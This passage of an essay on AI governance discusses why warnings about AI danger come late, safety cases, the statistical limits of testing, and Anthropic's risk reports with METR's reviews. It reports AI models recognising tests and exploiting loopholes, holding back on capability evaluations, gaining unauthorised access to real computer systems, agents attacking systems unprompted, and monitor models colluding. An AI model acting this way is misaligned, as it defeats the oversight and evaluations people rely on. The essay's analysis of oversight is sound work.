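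A developer that cannot prove a model is safe might instead prove that it can shut the model down within an hour of an alarm. That ability would protect against harm that builds up over days, but not against a model that had already copied itself to other computers.

### Why evidence about AI arrives late

Models change faster than researchers can study them. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Suppose capability doubles every four months and a careful study of one model takes a year to design, run and publish. By the time the study appears, the best models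 would be eight times as capable as the one it describes. A developer can then dismiss an alarming result by saying it has since fixed the problem, and critics can object that a reassuring result doesn't apply to the stronger new model.

Some harms require an ability that earlier models lack. If a model cannot carry out a long deception, its clean record is little evidence about a successor that can. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those flights encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings, but they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each flight would survive nine flights about 39% of the time. Past success is even weaker evidence about AI, because each new model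 differs from the ones before it.

Tests before release may also fail to predict what a model does in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. Some models can change their behaviour depending on the setting, according to a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP. Other tests measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many benchmarks meant to show that AI systems are harmless mostly reflected general ability. A higher score on those benchmarks might therefore mean only that the model is more capable, not that it is safer.

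AI companies hold much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the faults but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on their causes. They also quote legal advice warning companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opponent in a lawsuit could use the documents. Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of a model's hacking ability could help criminals. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an omission is justified or merely convenient. Even Amodei, who wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, refers readers to a redacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

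People also adjust to each warning. Yudkowsky (2017) gives the example of chess in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence, the ability to handle any intellectual task, to become world champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky thinks this reaction is often correct, because the first impressive feats machines achieve tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. But people can react the same way even when a feat is a real warning.

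### Smoke without a fire alarm

Even good evidence may not lead to action if everyone waits for someone else to react. Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When students sat in groups of three, anyone responded in only three of the eight groups, although the smoke became thick enough to make people cough. If each student had been as likely to respond as when alone, at least one member of a group would have responded about 98% of the time. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded 10% of the time.

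Yudkowsky concludes that the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of the fire. A fire alarm removes that fear, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people leave the building when it sounds. He predicts that AI will produce many warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm. Until general AI exists, people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near, and respected experts will still be saying that it is decades away.

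Yudkowsky supports this with cases in which even the leading experts were badly wrong. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. But Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, and he doesn't count how often a forecast of fifty years turns out to be right.

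A survey he cites is better evidence, because its 352 respondents, all AI researchers, gave very different forecasts depending on how the question was worded. One group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, while the group asked when machines could fully take over every occupation gave the same chance within 121 years. One reader of the essay suggested that the second group gave a later date because it had first answered questions about particular jobs. Whatever the cause, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on the wording are a poor guide to when preparations should begin.

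Yudkowsky goes too far in saying that there will never be an alarm. Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments and companies could likewise agree beforehand how they will respond to certain test results, so that nobody looks foolish for acting on them. Some insiders have also responded to early signs of danger. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, citing the recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being told to. But he added that people could easily dismiss the incident because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

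### Dangers that only specialists can see

Evidence that convinces specialists may be illegible to everyone else. Wei Dai, whose distinction between legible and illegible problems was introduced earlier, assumes that leaders hold back an AI system while they can see unsolved problems with it. If researchers solve those problems, the leaders go ahead sooner, which leaves less time to deal with the problems the leaders cannot see. He concludes that work on visible problems may do more harm than good, and that helping leaders see a hidden problem is worth almost as much as solving it.

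His later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples. Attackers may have a lasting advantage over defenders, advanced AI systems may coordinate so well that power becomes concentrated, and people tend to neglect risks while trying to do good. Testing a single model would not reveal any of these dangers. He finds it hard not to despair of making all of them clear to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort.

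One of the readers who doubted that leaders wait noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", a problem anyone could see. Wei Dai himself reports an objection, which he associates with the researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a visible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a less visible one. For example, making present models behave as intended may be necessary for making far more capable models do so. This seems right for technical problems that build on each other, but it is less reassuring about political dangers such as the concentration of power.

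Moving the burden of proof to developers does not remove this difficulty. A developer that has to prove safety will address the dangers the regulator asks about, so a model may pass if the regulator has overlooked a danger. A good rule would therefore let outside specialists raise dangers not on the official list and require the developer to answer them.

### Does a warning leave enough time?

After the first warning, people have to notice it, agree on what to do, and act. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about AI in robots and other machines, describes similar stages. Its authors fear that public institutions observe, interpret and respond to the effects of the technology much more slowly than companies deploy it. A warning comes in time only if

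time to notice + time to agree + time to act < time from first warning to serious harm.

Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the first warning appears when capability reaches a fraction *f* of the dangerous level. The time left is then *d* × log₂(1/*f*), which is one doubling from half the dangerous level and two from a quarter. If the whole response takes six months and capability doubles every four months, a warning at half the dangerous level comes too late because it leaves only four months, while a warning at a quarter leaves eight months, which is enough. If capability doubles every two months, even a warning at a quarter leaves only four months and comes too late.

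| Level at which the warning appears | Time left if capability doubles every four months | Time left if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 months: too late | 2 months: too late |
| One quarter | 8 months: in time | 4 months: too late |
| One eighth | 12 months: in time | 6 months: no margin |
| One sixteenth | 16 months: in time | 8 months: in time |

These numbers are invented, and no single scale measures real capability. But the calculation shows why a change of speed can matter as much as the warning. Suppose a government receives the warning at a quarter of the dangerous level and plans for eight months. If the first doubling takes four months and the second only two, the government has six months, and its response ends just as the danger arrives. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the entire internet.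 If he is right and the response takes six months, it has to begin within the next six months, and possibly at once.

Acting on earlier warnings would help, but they are less reliable. At a sixteenth of the dangerous level, a model may show only a hint of the ability, and many such hints will never develop into a danger. Acting on them means accepting more false alarms, which makes sense if missing a danger would be far worse than a false alarm and the response is easy to reverse.

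The other remedy is to respond faster. Suppose that the six months consist of two to notice the warning, three to agree on a response and one to act. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, and suggests emergency phone lines like those of the American nuclear regulator. That could cut the time to notice from two months to a day, but the whole response would still take four months and a day. If capability doubles every four months, a response to a warning at half the dangerous level would then finish a day too late. If governments had also agreed in advance how to respond to each kind of warning, and this cut the three months to one, the response would take about two months and finish in time.

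Some harms spread too quickly for regulators to wait for clear proof. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a flaw in an automated trading tool that many firms use. Regulators may have to step in before the losses occur, and they may need automated oversight because people cannot check so many users.

Running out of time is mainly a problem when development continues by default. If critics carry the burden of proof, models keep improving while people notice a danger, argue about it and act. If the developer carries it, the model is on hold during the argument, and a slow decision delays the product. Late evidence is therefore a strong reason to put the burden on developers for dangers that could develop faster than governments can respond. It is a much weaker reason for harms that leave years to react. Shifting the burden also does not help if one developer waits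 while a rival keeps going.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

People who oppose early restrictions on AI often ask for "evidence-based policy". Casper and colleagues quote Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". They also quote a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that postponing rules until there is enough evidence can make it harder to collect, because the rules themselves might produce it.

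They also recognise a tactic from disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased research and insisted that nobody yet knew enough to act. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped to run such a campaign and later wrote that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues point out that the 2024 article did not disclose the links that five of its 17 authors had to businesses, including Meta and several AI start-ups.

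This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more evidence, but it does not show that the demand is wrong. Someone who owns shares in an AI company may still have a sound objection to a particular forecast. All four disputes concerned dangers that proved real, so they are little help in judging how often doubters are right. The European Environment Agency's first collection of late lessons has the same weakness.

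Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument when they distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules are how governments learn about the risks. The paper lists 15 process measures. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

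The downsides look modest by comparison. If a registration rule covers some harmless models by mistake, a few companies fill in unnecessary forms. Developers may fear that the information they provide will lead to stricter rules later, and Casper and colleagues concede that this can happen. They reply that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

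Bommasani and his co-authors have since moved close to this view. By July 2025 they were recommending that governments encourage tests before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises where AI researchers from around the world agree, also asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

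The two groups still differ over which models a rule should cover and what counts as a risk. Bommasani and his co-authors want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They also warn against deciding which developers have duties solely by the computing power or money spent on training. Casper and colleagues accept that these are crude measures, but think they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate models well.

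Process rules cannot settle whether to stop a model. They shorten the time it takes to notice a danger, but months of argument may still follow. To address that delay, Bommasani and his co-authors suggest deciding how to respond to a given piece of evidence before it appears, an approach borrowed from fields such as disaster policy. People who disagree about whether AI will ever show a certain ability can still agree on what to do if it does.

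### Reasons to expect a timely warning

Past regulation gives some grounds for optimism. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation in rich democracies and finds that control often lagged behind technology but usually caught up. For example, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads but eventually cleaned them up. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing a known pollutant, so regulators can understand the harm without fully understanding the technology. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, has done far less damage than many people expected.

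AI may follow a similar course. If capabilities grow gradually, weaker models should cause small accidents before stronger ones can cause large ones, giving people time to improve their defences. Software companies can fix the weaknesses AI finds. Suppliers of biological materials can check their customers more carefully, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI. In a 2024 book that Casper and colleagues quote, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI are not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them. They don't want governments to act on such speculative estimates.

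Like Gans's case for learning from real use, this optimism suits harms such as online fraud better than sudden or irreversible ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts late control as a success only where the natural environment can tolerate the damage without suddenly collapsing. It places AI among the hardest technologies to manage because the name covers many different abilities whose risks depend on how people use them. The article credits the nuclear record to precautions built into equipment, training and daily routines, so that record is better evidence for early safeguards than for waiting.

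Defences also take time to put in place. A company that needs three months to repair its software gains little from a warning one month before an attack. If, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, it can't be shown to be low either, so their argument doesn't settle who should carry the burden of proof.

### Would a pause in 2023 have taught anything?

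Early action can also waste time that would be more useful later. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Amodei, who now wants to slow development, still thinks it "made little sense back then", because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show these behaviours, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

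His argument rests on the earlier point that waiting helps only if researchers learn enough in the meantime. He is probably right about experiments on deception, which require agents that can deceive. But many causes of delay are not technical. In 2023 governments could have hired experts, written reporting rules and agreed on what evidence would stop a training run, without a more powerful model to study. Yudkowsky, borrowing a comparison from Stuart Russell, says that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. That is a good argument for early preparation, though not necessarily for an early pause, since governments could have done this work while development continued. A pause would have given them more time, but they might not have used it.

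Amodei also runs a company that has built and sold more powerful models since 2023, so he has an interest in believing that an early pause would have been pointless. His current proposal is less convenient for him because it would slow his company too.

Next year's models will nearly always be more informative to study than this year's, so a developer could keep using the argument for waiting to postpone a pause until it came too late. Anyone who relies on that argument should name in advance the abilities that would make a model worth pausing to study, and check that they will appear early enough for the research to finish before models become dangerous. If capability doubles every four months and development continues, a year of research has to begin before models reach an eighth of the dangerous level. A pause would relax that deadline, but only if all the developers close to the dangerous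 level joined it.

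## Can a developer show that a frontier AI system is safe?

Clear warnings may come too late, which is a good argument for making developers show that their systems are safe before they go ahead. To do that, they need a way to show it. The usual proposal is a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Bengio and colleagues want from developers. Some nuclear, railway and petrochemical companies already have to write one and get a regulator's approval before they can build or operate.

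According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), safety cases became popular after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown safety by following design rules, which gave them little reason to ask whether the plant as a whole was safe. A company writing a safety case has to answer that question itself. It may choose its own methods, but as well as reporting test results, it has to explain why they mean that the system is safe enough.

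### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about an outcome. In an example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer claims that an AI model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer then breaks this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, such as that the model lacks each of several dangerous abilities, and supports each with evidence, such as test results or expert judgments. Reviewers check whether the evidence supports the smaller claims and whether those claims together imply the main one. They presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

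The developer must also state the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sample, these allow for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Describing the conditions is harder for a general-purpose model than for a railway, because millions of people may use the model in ways that nobody has listed. A developer could make its task easier by claiming less, for example that the model is safe for one application.

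There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who work with them think they do. Critics say safety cases give false assurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people preparing the case had assumed an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe anyway and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

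### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments about AI into four kinds, which they explain by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, just as a robber who is still an infant could not steal anything.
- A control argument holds that safeguards such as monitoring would stop a system that might otherwise cause one, as a prison stops a robber.
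- A trustworthiness argument holds that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- A deference argument relies on the word of another AI system that judges safety at least as well as human experts do, much as the diamond's owner might rely on the head of a security company.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. Inability arguments are the easiest to make, but they fail once a model acquires the ability in question. This has already happened with hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. A developer of such a model can still argue that its safeguards work or that the model is trustworthy, but those arguments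 are harder to support. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

### Can a model help a novice make a weapon?

Suppose a developer makes an inability argument that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers can't safely let people try to make one, so they use proxy tasks. These are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not give useful help with a real weapon. The developer then has to establish all four points below.

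| What the developer must show | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that fails the proxy tasks could not give useful help | Experts agree that the tasks cover the hardest steps for a novice | The model helps with a hard step that no task covers |
| The model cannot do the tasks | It scores badly even after extra training on correct answers | A new way of prompting sharply raises its scores |
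| The testers tried as hard as a real attacker would | Records show their skills, methods and time | Outside testers quickly find a method they missed |
| The model will stay this weak while people use it | Its scores are far below the danger level, and its weights are secure | New software makes it much more capable, or thieves copy and retrain it |

A model may fail a proxy task because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it held back. Clymer and colleagues consider extra training on correct answers the best check for hidden ability, but say researchers don't yet understand well when it works.

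The argument fails if any of the four points fails. If reviewers are 90% sure of each point, and the points are independent, they can be only about 66% sure that the whole argument holds. To be 95% sure of the whole, they would have to be nearly 99% sure of each point. If the argument fails, the developer has not met its burden of proof, although the failure doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

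### How much can clean tests prove?

Other claims are about how often a system fails, and here there is a simple limit on what testing can show. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, because any system with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test series. So

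(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. A claim of less than one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one fails.

A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. If 700 million people each make one request a week, a model with that rate fails 700 times a week. This is tolerable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a workable plan for a weapon. A small test can easily miss failures that are common in use. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests, but it would fail about 7,000 times a week at the same level of use.

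A developer may be able to afford three million automated tests of short conversations, provided that a grader can reliably recognise failures. If the grader misses half the failures, the developer needs six million tests. Three million tasks that each take an AI agent a day would cost far more, and nobody could recruit three million novices for a weapons study.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, described this limit for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They concluded that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that such software needs. By the 3/*n* rule, showing fewer than one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Showing the AI risk claimed in the sample safety case, 1 in 10 million per year, would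 take about 30 million years without such a disaster, so a developer would have to support that claim in some other way.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if all you know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again. Ten years without failure therefore give about a 50% chance of ten more. Anyone who wants to be much more confident needs other knowledge, such as an understanding of the design, which is hard to get for a neural network.

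### Several safeguards at once

Engineers often deal with rare failures by adding independent safeguards. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million cases. Showing that one safeguard fails no more than once in 100 cases takes about 300 trials without a failure, so 900 trials seem to be enough to support a claim that would take three million if the safeguards were tested together.

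The smaller number of tests is enough only if the safeguards fail independently. If one case in 1,000 defeats all three for the same reason, the true rate of joint failure is at least 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated rate. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written programs side by side. They argued that experiments could not show that the programs failed independently at such low rates, because that would take as many tests as the method was supposed to save.

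AI developers face the same problem when they use some models to monitor others. Clymer and colleagues describe an arrangement in which several models would have to misbehave at once to cause a catastrophe. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, one deceptive input may fool all of them, and they might cooperate with each other. Developers can reduce some of these risks, for example by training the monitors on different data, but they have to identify each shared cause first.

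### When tests differ from real use

The 3/*n* bound also requires the trials to resemble real use. Real users include people who search for weaknesses, sometimes with more time and ingenuity than the testers had. A model that very rarely fails on ordinary requests can still fail often on requests from these users.

The problem is worse if a system behaves differently because it is being tested. The 3/*n* limit then applies only to its failure rate in tests. Suppose a system recognises 99% of three million trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30,000 trials are informative, and at best they support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every trial, three million clean results put no limit on its failure rate in use. Testers who don't know how many trials it recognised can't correct for this.

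Models' ability to recognise tests has already affected reviews of safety arguments. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that this ability might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

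A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and the systems it broke into belonged to real organisations. Any safety argument that relied on those tests being isolated would have contained a false claim.

Developers can reduce the gap between test conditions and real use by releasing a model in stages, so that conditions never change much at once. A staged release would reveal a gradual rise in scattered failures. But Clymer and colleagues caution that it might give no warning if many AI systems behaved well until they had a chance to take control together. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect safety cases to need more evidence about how models work internally and what their training rewarded. Even developers lacked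 that understanding in 2024.

### Agents that no test can clear

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that no safety test would be good enough for highly capable agents that plan over long periods to obtain as much reward as possible. Such an agent might find that the surest way to keep receiving reward is to stop people from interfering. Testers could check for this by giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, which would be dangerous, or a fake one, which would show little if the agent could tell it was fake. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

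Two of the co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also signed the *Science* paper, which proposes that developers present safety cases. The two positions are compatible because the burden of proof in the *Science* paper grows with a system's abilities, and developers of the strongest agents could not meet it by testing.

The argument is convincing about testing alone, but it may not cover frontier models. They learn first from human text and only later from rewards, so they may not pursue reward as single-mindedly as the agents in the argument. It also leaves open whether researchers could learn an agent's aims from its internal workings. If they could do so reliably, they would not have to offer it a chance to escape.

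### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

The most detailed recent test of a developer's safety argument concerns Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 report, which covers models up to 15 July, raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

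Anthropic supports the new rating with eight claims. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment has gone unnoticed. It also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The argument combines inability, trustworthiness and control. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review is useful as a check for mistakes, but it could count as independent support only if there were separate reasons to trust Claude.

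The wording makes the overall risk hard to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that a severely misaligned model goes unnoticed and the safeguards fail to stop its harm is then 2%, before allowing for the limits of the model's abilities. If the same words mean 1% and 75%, the chance is 0.25%, one-eighth as high. A reader who accepts every claim still can't tell whether the risk meets a numerical limit.

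On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) leaned towards agreeing that the risk was low. They did so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

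These conclusions are consistent, because one is about the probability of danger and the other is about the standard of proof. METR's review would not help critics who had to prove that the models were dangerous, since METR's best guess was that the risk was low. But judging by the same review, Anthropic could not meet a standard that required it to rule out misalignment with confidence. METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken with time, since limited ability is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about more capable successors.

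METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, and they described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing. However, it had withheld some examples from the public version of its risk report, and after seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

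METR had much more access for its 5 November review of the danger that AI will speed up its own development. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could say whether it had and whether important findings depended on the missing material. A companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment.

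### Would reviewers approve dangerous models?

Some people want to slow AI development by requiring safety cases. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model would neither cause harm nor escape human control, and would have to halt development until it had answered their objections. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects that auditors would approve dangerous models. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments about complicated documents, under great pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

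Approval from auditors who can barely tell dangerous models from safe ones might be only weak evidence of safety. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the auditors reject half of the dangerous models and a fifth of the safe ones. They approve 50 dangerous models and 720 safe ones, so about 6.5% of the approved models are dangerous, compared with 10% before the review. The approval would do more harm than good if it persuaded governments that the danger had almost gone.

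Buhl and colleagues agree that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, but they conclude that a developer that can't make an adequate case should not deploy the system. Their disagreement with Westover is about what auditors would do under pressure. The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the regulator had partly delegated to Boeing employees, is evidence for Westover's view. METR's willingness to call Anthropic's report inadequate is some evidence against it, but METR had no power to stop anything. An auditor whose verdict could cost a company billions of dollars would face much more pressure.

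Westover raises other objections that would apply even if auditors could always recognise a dangerous deployment. Thieves might steal the method for building a dangerous model from a company that never deployed one. A company that plans to stop only when its next model is dangerous might not stop in time. Rivals may not believe a promise to stop later, whereas stopping now would show that the company meant it. A company might also avoid releasing its models or testing their hacking skills because either could produce evidence against them, and the public would then know less about what AI can do.

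He also worries that auditors might favour some companies, or halt development for so long that an adversary takes the lead. He would rather limit AI research directly, without waiting for a mature science of risk assessment. His objections are stronger against using safety cases as the only check on development than against requiring one for each deployment in addition to better security and earlier limits.

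### Evidence that outsiders can check

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about verification (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can.

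Publishing the evidence would let competing companies learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to repeat it. Sharing that much privately is legally and socially difficult. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from faster development. It would also let people judge the evaluators, since nobody can easily tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator investigated well or was too friendly to the company. METR tried to meet this standard of openness when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

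Cotra accepts that companies will have to redact some evidence. But if the most informative evidence is also the most sensitive, redaction will weaken her approach by removing what outsiders most need to see. They would then have to rely on an evaluator that has full access, and would need some other way to judge whether that evaluator is trustworthy.

### Arguments that others can challenge

The best reply to these critics is that even a poor written argument gives people specific steps to challenge, which they don't have if the company has only said that it takes safety seriously. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May 2026, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

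Having to show evidence to outsiders can also reveal mistakes that a company missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests for unauthorised access and found three incidents. While assembling records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

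Written arguments are more useful if someone has the job of attacking them. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" and that a regulator weigh it against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. They take the idea of a risk case from Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod crash. They want the regulator to pay for the risk case if necessary, so that at least as much expert effort goes into finding dangers as into arguing that there are none. Otherwise the developer would usually have the more polished document, because it has more staff and better access.

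A challenge to a safety case must also be able to change the regulator's decision. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could at first require developers to submit safety cases without having the power to block a release. This would give officials practice without much burden, but development would still go ahead by default, even if a review found severe flaws. If a regulator uses safety cases to grant permission, it should be able to withdraw that permission when new evidence invalidates the argument.

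## Who carries the burden under today's company rules and laws?

American and European regulators do not approve frontier models before release. A developer normally decides whether its model is safe enough, under a policy that it wrote and can change. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Governments have since passed laws that require developers to disclose more, and European officials can now intervene.

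### The "cannot rule out" trigger

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the threshold needs its own burden of proof. A company could wait for proof that the model is dangerous before adding safeguards. Under a "cannot rule out" trigger, it must instead add them unless it can show the model has not reached the threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring "an affirmative case" that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had previously relied on tests specified in advance, which it thought might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early.

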